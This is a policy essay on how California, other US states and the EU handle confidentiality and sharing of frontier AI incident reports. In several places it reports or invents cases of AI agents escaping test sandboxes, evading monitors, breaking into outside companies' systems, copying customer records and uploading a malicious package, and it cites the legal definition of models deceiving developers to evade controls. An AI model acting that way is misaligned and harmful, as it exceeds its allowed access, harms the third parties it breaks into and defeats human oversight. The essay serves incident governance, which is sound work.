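# Protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security when governments share AI safety incident information

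## What an AI incident report contains, and what harm its release could do

An AI incident report is an account of an AI failure or near failure that a developer, an employee or a member of the public gives to a government body. California and the European Union now require such reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As in aviation and other hazardous industries, sharing information about one company's failure can help others avoid repeating it. But the details that help engineers prevent a failure may also help a competitor, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. Officials who hold a report therefore have to decide who else may read it and how much they may see.

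*AI Incident Management*, a presentation for the US standards agency NIST (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), divides incidents into attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, and harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several official reporting forms, which differ in how much detail they require about either kind. The European Commission's form covers when the incident began, when it ended, when someone detected it, which version of the product was involved, what went wrong and the likely cause. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, would add detailed technical documentation. Sidhu and colleagues attribute the variation to a lack of agreement about what the reports are for. A report that has to explain causes needs many of the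 sensitive facts that can be left out of one that only flags events for later investigation.

The problem is greater with AI agents, which use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) write that someone investigating an attack on an agent would want every message, the model's written reasoning, each tool call and its reply, and the authentication tokens the agent used. Such a log might contain working credentials for other people's systems. They therefore distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the facts a report should disclose, and they treat where to draw that line as an open research question.

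### From the developer to the public

A report can pass through three stages. First, the developer sends it to a government body. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, takes reports through a confidential channel, which it describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Second, that body shares the report, or facts from it, with another public body or selected companies. Third, publication makes the report, or facts from it, available to everyone.

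Industry usage is a little different. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, describes reporting as a one-way notice to an authority within a deadline, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society (NIST workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026).

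An incident report may lose its protection when one government agency passes it to another. California exempts these reports from its own public-records law, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, but that exemption applies only to California's agencies. If the state gave a copy to a federal agency, a journalist could request it from that agency, and federal law would govern the request. Even where a public-records exemption lets an agency refuse an outsider's request, it does not by itself settle whether the agency may give the report to another agency or volunteer some of the facts.

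### Four concerns, and two that resemble them

Under California's statute, officials must guard against harm to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Releasing one document may risk all four harms, but each comes about differently.

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A rival could use an incident report to copy a training method that took months of experiments to develop, but only if the report describes the method. A rival learns nothing about how to build an agent from reading "The agent deleted a customer's files." Pustozerova and colleagues also raise the possibility that someone might attack a system whose operator has a duty to report, purely to force confidential information into the report.

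The cybersecurity risk is that a released report could help an attacker. It may reveal a flaw that nobody has yet repaired, or how a company defends itself, such as what its monitoring software looks for and how long its staff take to respond. The danger from a revealed flaw fades as users install a repair, but the danger from revealed defences lasts until the company changes them.

Releasing an incident report can endanger the public if it teaches readers how to cause harm. In one of Raunak and Cihon's examples, a person uses a model for help in creating a biological weapon. A report that quoted the model's answer would give the same help to everyone who read it, even if the model was later fixed. But withholding a report can also endanger the public, because people exposed to a hazard usually need to know about it.

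The last concern is that a foreign state could learn what a country's AI systems can do or where they are weak. The Forum's slides for NIST list advanced cyber capabilities among the subjects on which developers exchange information only through trusted channels. If an unreleased model broke into a well-defended network, a foreign intelligence service that heard about it would learn how far the developer had got, and perhaps which networks a similar model could enter. This concern has no obvious end date, and it is the hardest for outsiders to test because the evidence for it may also be secret.

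Developers also worry about embarrassment and lawsuits, and the same labels are often used for these concerns. "Competitive harm" can mean that rivals copy a method or that customers leave when they hear about a failure, but only the copying involves a trade secret. The Department of Justice's guide to federal records law cites a 2013 district court ruling that damage to a company's reputation does not make information "commercial". Fear of lawsuits deserves more sympathy, since it can stop a company from reporting at all, but keeping reports secret withholds more than is needed to address that fear. A legislature can instead offer a safe harbour, a promise that those who report will be spared some penalties or legal uses of the report, and still let the public read what happened.

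### What US records law protects

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for records it holds. The agency must release them unless an exemption applies, and three exemptions matter most here. Exemption 1 covers information properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute shields from release. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that comes from a "person" outside the federal government and is privileged or confidential. Companies and state governments both count as persons, so a report that California passed to a federal agency could still qualify.

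The leading courts read "trade secret" narrowly in FOIA cases. Since 1983 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC has limited the term to things like plans, formulas and processes with a direct link to production. In 2001 it ruled that the features and performance of airbags were not trade secrets, because they describe the finished product. By the same logic, a developer's training method would qualify far more easily than an account of what its AI agent did.

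Most disputes are about whether information is "confidential", and the Supreme Court changed the test for that in 2019. A newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture for food-stamp sales at individual shops, a request that covered about 321,000 retailers, according to the Department of Justice. Under a test dating from 1974, the government had to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The trial court found the predicted harm speculative and ordered release. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court reversed that decision and dropped the harm test. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court did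 not decide whether the assurance is essential. Justice Breyer, writing for three justices, would have kept a milder harm test, under which release must cause genuine harm to the owner's business and embarrassment would not be enough.

The ruling favours developers because they routinely keep most details of their failures private. But a court must still find that the information is commercial, and the precedents in the Justice Department's guide differ on what qualifies. One court held that records of medical emergencies on aircraft were not commercial because the emergencies were chance events that happened to occur in flight. Another treated safety reports from nuclear power plants as commercial because their release could affect the utilities' fortunes. An AI agent's escape from a test seems closer to the nuclear case, since the failure comes from the product itself. However, the federal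 appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 2023 that information is not commercial merely because its disclosure would have commercial consequences.

Several courts have held that a company cannot claim confidentiality if the agency announced beforehand that it would publish the information. An agency can therefore settle much of the argument over confidentiality before any incident occurs by marking on its form which answers it will publish.

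A separate rule, which Congress added to FOIA in 2016, may partly replace the old harm test. It lets an agency withhold a record only if the agency reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Courts disagree about what this adds to Exemption 4. The federal appeals court in New York looks for harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, while a district court in California has held that the loss of privacy is enough harm.

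Federal officials also have a personal reason for caution. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, forbids federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or "style of work" without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. Prosecutors must prove that the employee knew that official policy, regulation or law forbade the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, which helps protect employees who make honest mistakes. But the Act sets no penalty for withholding too much, so a cautious employee has a reason to withhold when in doubt. The Act does not cover state employees, so the protection for a report also changes when it moves from a federal agency to a state one.

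### One invented report, field by field

The following incident is invented. In March, a frontier developer tests an agent in an environment whose only outside connection is a program that fetches software packages. The agent finds a flaw in that program and uses it to reach the internet. It then enters a freight company's booking system and copies 2,000 customer records. The developer's monitoring software raises no alarm, and an engineer discovers the breach two days later. Federal guidance would call this a control incident because the agent took significant actions that it wasn't instructed to take and that broke its operator's limits. The maker of the package-fetching program releases a fix in April, and nearly all users have installed it by June.

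The developer's report has eight fields.

| Field | Which concern applies | How long it lasts | Who could use the field safely in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | None alone; combined with other fields it may reveal the victim (cybersecurity) | Until the freight company secures its system | Everyone, if the notice gives only the month |
| Model | National security, if the model is unreleased and unusually capable | Until the developer announces the model, or longer if its abilities remain sensitive | Government evaluators; the public can learn that it was a model in testing |
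| Harm | None, if the description omits the method | No delay | Everyone |
| Victim | Cybersecurity: other attackers learn of a weak target | Probably weeks | The victim, the police and cybersecurity agencies; the public can learn the industry |
| Flaw used | Cybersecurity; also national security if government systems run the program | Until users install the repair, here June | The program's maker, and trusted staff at other companies that run it |
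| Safeguard that failed | Cybersecurity; trade secrets if the monitor's design is original | Until the developer replaces the monitor; longer for the design | Other developers, who need the type of failure more than the design |
| Training details | Trade secrets; sometimes national security | Possibly years | The regulator's technical staff, if the cause lies in training |
| Repair | Cybersecurity, because a repair points to the flaw | Until users install it | Everyone who runs the program, as soon as it is ready |

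In March the government could tell the public that a model had left its test environment, entered a transport company's system and copied 2,000 records. In June it could also disclose the flaw and how it was repaired. It could name the company too, if the company had secured its system and had no separate claim to privacy. The government could disclose the monitor's failure once the developer had replaced the monitor. The training details might stay secret for years, but few readers outside the regulator would need them.

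A rule that treats the whole report as one secret has to keep all of it secret for as long as any part needs protection. It would withhold the description of a flaw long after everyone had fixed it, because the same report contains a training recipe. FOIA partly avoids this by requiring agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, but an exemption for the entire report would not require this.

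One difficulty with splitting a report is that the published fields can reveal the withheld ones. Attackers routinely compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what a repair changed, so publishing the repair comes close to publishing the flaw. A month, an industry and a count of stolen records may be enough to identify the freight company if it was the only one to have a breach that spring. Aggregate reports, which give counts or patterns without identifying companies, still carry some risk. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how a company could submit fabricated reports, compare them with the published totals and infer details of a competitor's incident. They recommend categories broad enough that each holds a good number of reports, which is hard with only a handful of frontier developers. Somebody also has to reopen the file in June and again the next year, and the staff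 time this takes may be the most serious objection in practice.

### What readers could do with the facts

Events in July 2026 suggest that releasing incident information can prompt other developers to check their own systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered another company's systems. Its competitor Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the access.

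The bare fact that a model had got out of a supposedly sealed test set off the search, and nobody would have needed the other seven fields to act on it. The details of OpenAI's flaw contributed little, because OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Anthropic's had used an internet connection left open by mistake. This evidence is limited because OpenAI chose to publish, and no government had to weigh the decision. Anthropic divided its information much as the table does. It described the methods, named two of the three models and promised one lightly redacted transcript, but withheld the victims' names and the other transcripts.

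Public release also helps victims, and sharing between governments will not reach all of them. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An agency can contact the victims it knows about, but a public notice naming the package may be the only warning for owners of affected machines that nobody has identified.

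Legislators need the facts to find out whether the law covers the right events. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on harm that has already occurred, so it leaves out near misses, events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Whether leaving them out is sensible or dangerous depends on how many near misses there are and how bad they could have been. Counts and short descriptions would do much to answer that question, and neither needs to include details of how a model was trained.

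The public also needs to know when the regulator received reports, what it did about them and how long it took. Otherwise, people outside the agency cannot tell whether it ignored forty reports or received none. Much of this information originates with the government, and Exemption 4 does not cover information the government generates, except where a document restates facts that a company supplied.

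## California: confidential reports and a duty to weigh four risks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It requires frontier developers to report a narrow class of events to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). State officials may share these reports with other parts of government, but must consider four kinds of risk when they do.

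The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any developer that trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All covered developers have the same duty to report, but only large ones face a penalty under the act for failing to do so, of up to $1 million per violation.

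### Which events developers must report

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authority, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- People lose control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury.
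- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

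The invented agent's break-in to a freight company's booking system would probably not have to be reported, so the rules about who may read a report would not apply. The break-in injured nobody and did not involve theft of the model's weights. The developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that pointed to a much larger danger. California officials said that the real breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research group GovAI.

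A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to OES. If it finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public-safety agency. The act's public-records exemption covers only incident reports submitted to OES, so a police department that received the 24-hour notice would need another ground for refusing a journalist's request for it.

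Members of the public may also report to OES, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Employees whose job is to manage these risks may report separately to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the act forbids developers from retaliating against them. They can do so before anyone is harmed, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The state may therefore learn of a dangerous near miss from an employee when the company has no duty to report it.

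The act specifies only four items for an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not require the developer to explain how it trained the model, which safeguard failed or how to repair the flaw. A developer could comply fully without revealing anything a competitor would want, and the state could still keep the report confidential permanently.

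### The sharing clause, word by word

In the codified text on Counsel Stack, section 22757.13(e) provides that the Attorney General or OES "may transmit" incident reports and employees' reports to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". The two offices "shall strongly consider any risks related to" national security, trade secrets, public safety and the "cybersecurity of a frontier developer" "when transmitting reports".

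Because the section uses the word "may", it doesn't require either office to share a report. If OES learned that an agent had exploited a program used in the state's hospitals, the section would allow it to alert the health department but wouldn't require it to. Either office can share reports without the other's agreement. But developers file with OES, and the section doesn't require OES to forward reports to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue a developer for breaking the law.

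The list of recipients includes only government bodies, so it leaves out other developers, the victims of an incident and the public. It also omits cities, counties and foreign regulators. OES could send the federal government an account of how an agent escaped from its test environment, but the section gives it no express power to send the same account to another company that uses the same test software. Emergency agencies routinely issue warnings, so OES may well have that power under laws other than SB 53.

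"Shall" means that an official must consider the risks, but the official may strongly consider the risk to a trade secret and still send the report. "Strongly" presumably adds something to "consider", but the act does not define it, and it is hard to see how an outsider could prove that an official had considered a risk but not strongly enough.

"Any risks related to" is broad enough to cover slight or speculative dangers. Read literally, it also covers the danger of not sharing a report, since leaving a health department unaware of a flaw is a risk related to public safety. Someone inside OES arguing for disclosure could rely on that reading. But the clause's closing words weaken it by attaching the duty to the act of transmitting, so an official who does not send a report has no duty under this clause to consider the risks.

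The clause also protects frontier developers better than the companies their models break into, because it names the cybersecurity of the former but not the latter. The freight company in the invented example would have to rely on "public safety", a term that poorly fits a security weakness in one firm's booking system. The risk to national security is hard to weigh for a different reason. State emergency officials often cannot know whether a detail about an unreleased model would interest a foreign intelligence service. The section lets them send the report to federal agencies that might know, but does not require them to ask first.

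The clause contains no balancing test, so officials need not weigh the risks of sharing a report against what the recipient could do with it. Nor must they give reasons, warn the developer or obtain a promise of confidentiality from the recipient. The act also provides no appeal. A developer that learned of a planned transfer might still go to court, as Waymo did when it sued California's motor vehicle department to stop it releasing material that Waymo regarded as trade secrets. A state agency that wanted a report and didn't get one would have a much weaker case, because the clause says only that officials "may" share reports, which gives the agency no right to enforce. On balance the wording favours caution, because officials can breach the duty to consider the risks only if they share a report.

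### Why a legislature might want it this loose

There is a reasonable case for this much discretion. In 2025 the Legislature had almost no experience of the events it was regulating, so a detailed test would have been based on guesses. A rule against sharing trade secrets, for instance, would have stopped OES from giving federal evaluators training details even if they needed them to explain a failure. The "strongly consider" clause is less restrictive than it first appears, because it lets OES decide that these evaluators should have the secret.

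If a model had just helped someone make a pathogen, an official should be able to call a federal agency immediately, without first drafting findings on the four statutory factors. A formal balancing test would also give developers more grounds to sue, and a court order could delay a transfer for weeks. Written reasons might reveal the fact that the official meant to protect.

Discretion may also make reports more candid. The act requires only a short statement, so most of what OES learns beyond that will depend on what developers choose to add. A company that expected every report to circulate through Sacramento and Washington would add very little.

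These arguments are persuasive about the decision to share a particular report in an emergency, but much less so about what happens afterwards. OES could log each decision, with a sentence on why it shared or withheld the report, and show the log to a legislative committee in confidence once a year. This would not delay any transfer or expose any secret to the public. Without a record like this, the Legislature cannot tell whether officials use their discretion well.

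### From "consider" to "shall not include"

Three other provisions deal with the same four concerns, and they use different verbs.

The public-records exemption applies without any weighing of risks. It covers incident reports submitted to OES, employees' reports, and the assessments that large developers must send OES about catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any law that limits access to official records, so SB 53 contains a formal finding that releasing some of the information in these documents could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident." The finding does not mention trade secrets. The exemption is also broader than the finding justifies, because it covers the whole report even if only some of the information may be dangerous, and it continues after the response to the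 incident has ended.

An annual report is the closest the act comes to publication. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. OES "shall not include" anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that federal or state law would prohibit. OES must send its report to the Legislature and the Governor. The act doesn't use the word "publish", although legislative staff described the document as a public summary. OES can decline to review reports from members of the public, so the annual report may not cover them.

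Developers may also redact the documents they must publish where "necessary" to protect the same four interests or to comply with the law. These documents include a transparency report for each new frontier model and, for large developers, a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. In the published version, developers must describe the nature of any redaction and justify it, as far as secrecy allows. They must keep the unredacted text for five years.

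| Decision | Who makes it | Rule | Duty to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a report to another public body | Attorney General or OES | Must "strongly consider" any risks in the four areas | None |
| Answering a public-records request | OES | The whole report is exempt, whatever the risk | None in SB 53 |
| Writing the annual report on incidents | OES | "Shall not include" information that would compromise any of the four | None |
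| Publishing a framework or transparency report | The developer | May redact what is "necessary" to protect the four | Must describe and justify the redaction, and keep the original for five years |

It makes some sense that the rules for sharing and for the annual report differ, because anyone can read the annual report, while only a few officials can read the shared information. The sharing rule covers "any risks related to" trade secrets. The annual report rule has a much higher standard, covering only information that "would compromise" them, so a far-fetched danger should not keep a fact out of the report. But OES must leave out any fact that meets this standard, however useful it would be to the public.

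These rules should take more account of how much time has passed since an incident. Even after a developer has fixed a flaw and replaced the monitor that missed it, OES could not describe the incident in its annual report, which must be aggregated and anonymous. SB 53 has no procedure for publishing an account of a single incident, however old. It does not expressly forbid publication either, so OES could perhaps publish an account under its general powers if trade-secret law allowed.

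Oddly, the act requires a private company to explain a redacted paragraph but lets a public agency withhold an entire report without explanation. The duty to keep originals covers the documents that developers publish, but not the evidence of an incident. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) criticizes state AI laws more broadly for requiring developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

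Another provision could remove some incidents from California's reporting system. OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to detect or reduce catastrophic risk and has reporting standards at least as strict as California's. A developer could then comply with SB 53 by following the federal rules, even if they didn't require a report to the state. The records exemption covers only reports that reach OES, and the annual report covers only those OES has reviewed. An incident reported only to the federal government would therefore fall under federal records law and might never appear in California's annual report.

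### How the clauses changed in the Legislature

The sharing clause was meant to spread information more widely. In early July 2025 the bill sent incident reports to the Attorney General but provided no way to share them. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that if only the Attorney General saw the reports, officials who could respond to a serious risk might overlook it. Their analysis for a hearing on 16 July, *SB 53* (2025), records that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to several amendments in response. The amendments let the Attorney General share reports "at the Attorney General's discretion and in accordance with relevant law", and added the public-records exemption and the annual report.

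The duty to strongly consider risks was not in the July amendments but appears in the version of 5 September, according to the bill texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). By then the Legislature had also made OES, instead of the Attorney General, the recipient of incident reports. This may have helped developers speak freely, because OES cannot sue them.

The four concerns predate the clause. In early July they appeared only in the rule on what developers could redact from their published documents. The committee's amendments then used them to limit the annual report, and by September they also applied to sharing within government. The risks are much smaller when one public office confidentially shares information with another than when a company publishes it, which may explain why the Legislature chose a softer verb.

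It is less clear who asked for the duty to consider. Industry groups had raised the subjects it covers. In July the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that even describing a redaction could expose business strategies or vulnerabilities. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that detailed public safety protocols would help attackers. In September the Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote that the bill still raised concerns about trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September, reproduces their letter. But there they objected mainly to the risk assessments that developers would have to send OES every three months, and to having to justify redactions. The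 same analysis lists the Legislature's concessions to the bill's opponents, and the "strongly consider" clause is not among them. Industry pressure is a plausible explanation for the clause, but the analysis does not establish where it came from.

Other concessions on that list probably hurt the public more. The July bill would have required developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The September bill replaced these with confidential summaries for OES. The Legislature also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. Under the July text, any theft of a frontier model's weights would have counted, even if nobody was hurt, and so would a loss of control that damaged property. The Legislature also removed a category that the committee had added for a model that reached one of its developer's own danger thresholds for the first time. Winshell (2025) reported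 in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

Anthropic, however, supported the bill, arguing that without a common rule, companies under competitive pressure might cut back the safety information they already disclosed. This argument weakens some claims of competitive harm. A company that alone reveals its failures may lose customers to rivals that don't, but the disadvantage shrinks if every rival has to do the same.

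### What the state's advisers recommended

SB 53 drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024. The report recommended an adverse-event reporting system like those regulators use for medical complications and equipment failures. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the report also listed likely difficulties, including defining an adverse event and giving the government enough staff to monitor the reports.

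The law adopted the combination of compulsory and voluntary reports but serves only part of its purpose. The advisers wanted reporting to narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, and to let "both regulators and industry" coordinate on reducing risks, according to a passage quoted in the committee's July analysis. That requires the state to share lessons from the reports with companies. Under SB 53, developers report to the state, which may share information with other public bodies, but the only channel from the state to other developers is an anonymous annual summary.

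Both sides of the argument over secrecy can find support in the advisers' work. The trade groups' September letter cites it as a warning against the level of disclosure in the bill. But in the passage the letter quotes, the advisers accept that general details about the risks of AI models can be public without undermining security, especially where other models have already shown the same risks. They ask for care with "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities", and recommend telling those who can repair them before any broader disclosure. This does not support keeping a whole report confidential indefinitely. The advisers' distinction between general risks and specific flaws would have made a good basis for section 22757.13(e).

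In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on the law's implementation, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way of producing evidence, so that lawmakers need not choose between regulating too early on guesswork and too late after a disaster. They write that early choices, including how California triages information about AI incidents, will shape how the state manages risks for years, and that the state will need to ensure that the government receives sufficient information about serious incidents. If the aim is to produce evidence for future laws, the word "may" is a weakness, because OES could collect excellent evidence and never send the Legislature more than totals.

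Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Michael Chen helped write the Carnegie report. Cuéllar co-led the 2025 advisory group and now works at Anthropic, and Chen now works at OES. Their knowledge of the system gives the report some practical authority, although readers should remember that one works for a developer and the other for the agency that receives its reports.

### Practice in 2026

In May 2026 Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for the state's confidential reporting portal, quoted the statute but gave neither the number of reports received nor rules for deciding who else should see them. The act does not require OES to write such rules, and the only regulations it expressly provides for concern equivalent federal standards. The first figures should come with the annual report in 2027. Few events meet the definition, so that report could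 contain very few incidents, and if it contained only one, that incident would be hard to make anonymous.

Meanwhile, according to Kara's brief for GovAI, the public has been learning about incidents in other ways, from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers themselves and the companies that rogue agents had breached. The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and making sure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

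On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and OES to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order also revived ideas from the bill he had vetoed, including an emergency "kill switch".

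The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It proposes wider incident reporting, compulsory safety standards, independent testing and a state power to shut down dangerous models. The reporting proposal would test the confidentiality rules more than the shutdown power, which LAist put in the headline of *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The Legislature would have to act on the recommendations. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes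 office in January.

Wider reporting would make section 22757.13(e) matter far more. OES now has to decide who may read accounts of very rare disasters. With a broader definition, it would routinely receive accounts of agents getting through real defences, many describing flaws that nobody had yet repaired. Officials would repeatedly have to decide who may read them, and the instruction to "strongly consider" the risks would give them little help in deciding consistently. But the annual report would improve, because thirty incidents are easier to anonymise than two and can show a pattern. A legislature that widens the duty to report therefore has good reason to rewrite the rules on sharing in the same bill.

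### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles SB 53. It uses the same computing threshold, the same $500 million line for large developers and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). On 10 November the state opened a portal where large developers can register. New York also exempts incident reports from its public-records law. The main difference is the deadline, which is 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. A developer will seldom understand the cause of a failure after three days, so its first report to New York is likely to contain fewer technical secrets and more mistakes than its first report to California. The shorter deadline had some influence on SB 53. In July 2025 the Assembly committee's staff compared it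 with the bill's 15 days, and Wiener then agreed to add the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

Illinois has enacted a third law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Singer and colleagues name Illinois among the states that SB 53 inspired. Each state's exemption binds only its own agencies. A developer whose incident fell under more than one of these laws would file a separate report with each state, and a journalist could get the information from any one of them that released its copy. The states also have reason to compare reports, since one may have details that another lacks. SB 53 does not clearly allow this, because its list of recipients includes the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which most naturally means California's own. A California official who wanted to send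 a report to New York or Illinois would have to find authority in another law.

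## The European Union: professional secrecy and the public's right to documents

Officials who apply the EU's AI Act have a duty of professional secrecy, so they must keep what they learn through their work confidential. The Act requires developers to tell these officials far more about an incident than California's SB 53 does. But unlike SB 53, which exempts incident reports from California's public records law, the Act does not exempt them from the EU's law on public access to documents. A journalist can therefore ask the European Commission for a report, and can go to court if the Commission refuses.

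### Two duties to report

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The companies that develop these models and put them on the market, called providers, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. This duty and the Act's secrecy rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the amended *Article 113*. The Commission's power to fine these providers took effect a year later.

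*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires providers to report an incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where it occurred. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and notify the Commission immediately. Providers must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. California has no such rule about preserving evidence.

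Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it has no high-risk systems to cover until the rules defining them apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, delayed those rules until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Even then, Article 73 will mostly not cover systems already on the market unless their designs change significantly.

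The amendment also changed who will receive some of these reports. A company that builds both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will usually report to the AI Office. The office must then promptly pass the relevant information to the country where the company or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. If a hiring tool from a company with its European base in Dublin harmed applicants in Warsaw, the amendment would guarantee that the Irish authority received the information, but not that the Polish one did.

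### Deadlines, and what the form asks for

The Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The table compares the Code's deadlines, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, with those in Article 73.

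| Type of harm | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) | Article 73 (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

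Under the Code, the time allowed for reporting an incident starts when the developer becomes aware, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The cybersecurity row would matter most for the invented break-in at the freight company. California would probably not require the developer to report it. If the company were in Rotterdam, the Code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks would seem to apply. The break-in probably also falls within the Act's own definition, which prevails over the Code's, because the agent copied 2,000 customer records and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The developer might object that the Act's definition doesn't mention cyberattacks. A stronger objection is that the agent was still in testing.

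On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template follows the Code's list of nine items, seven of which belong in the first report: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The chain of events and the response can both reveal an unrepaired flaw.

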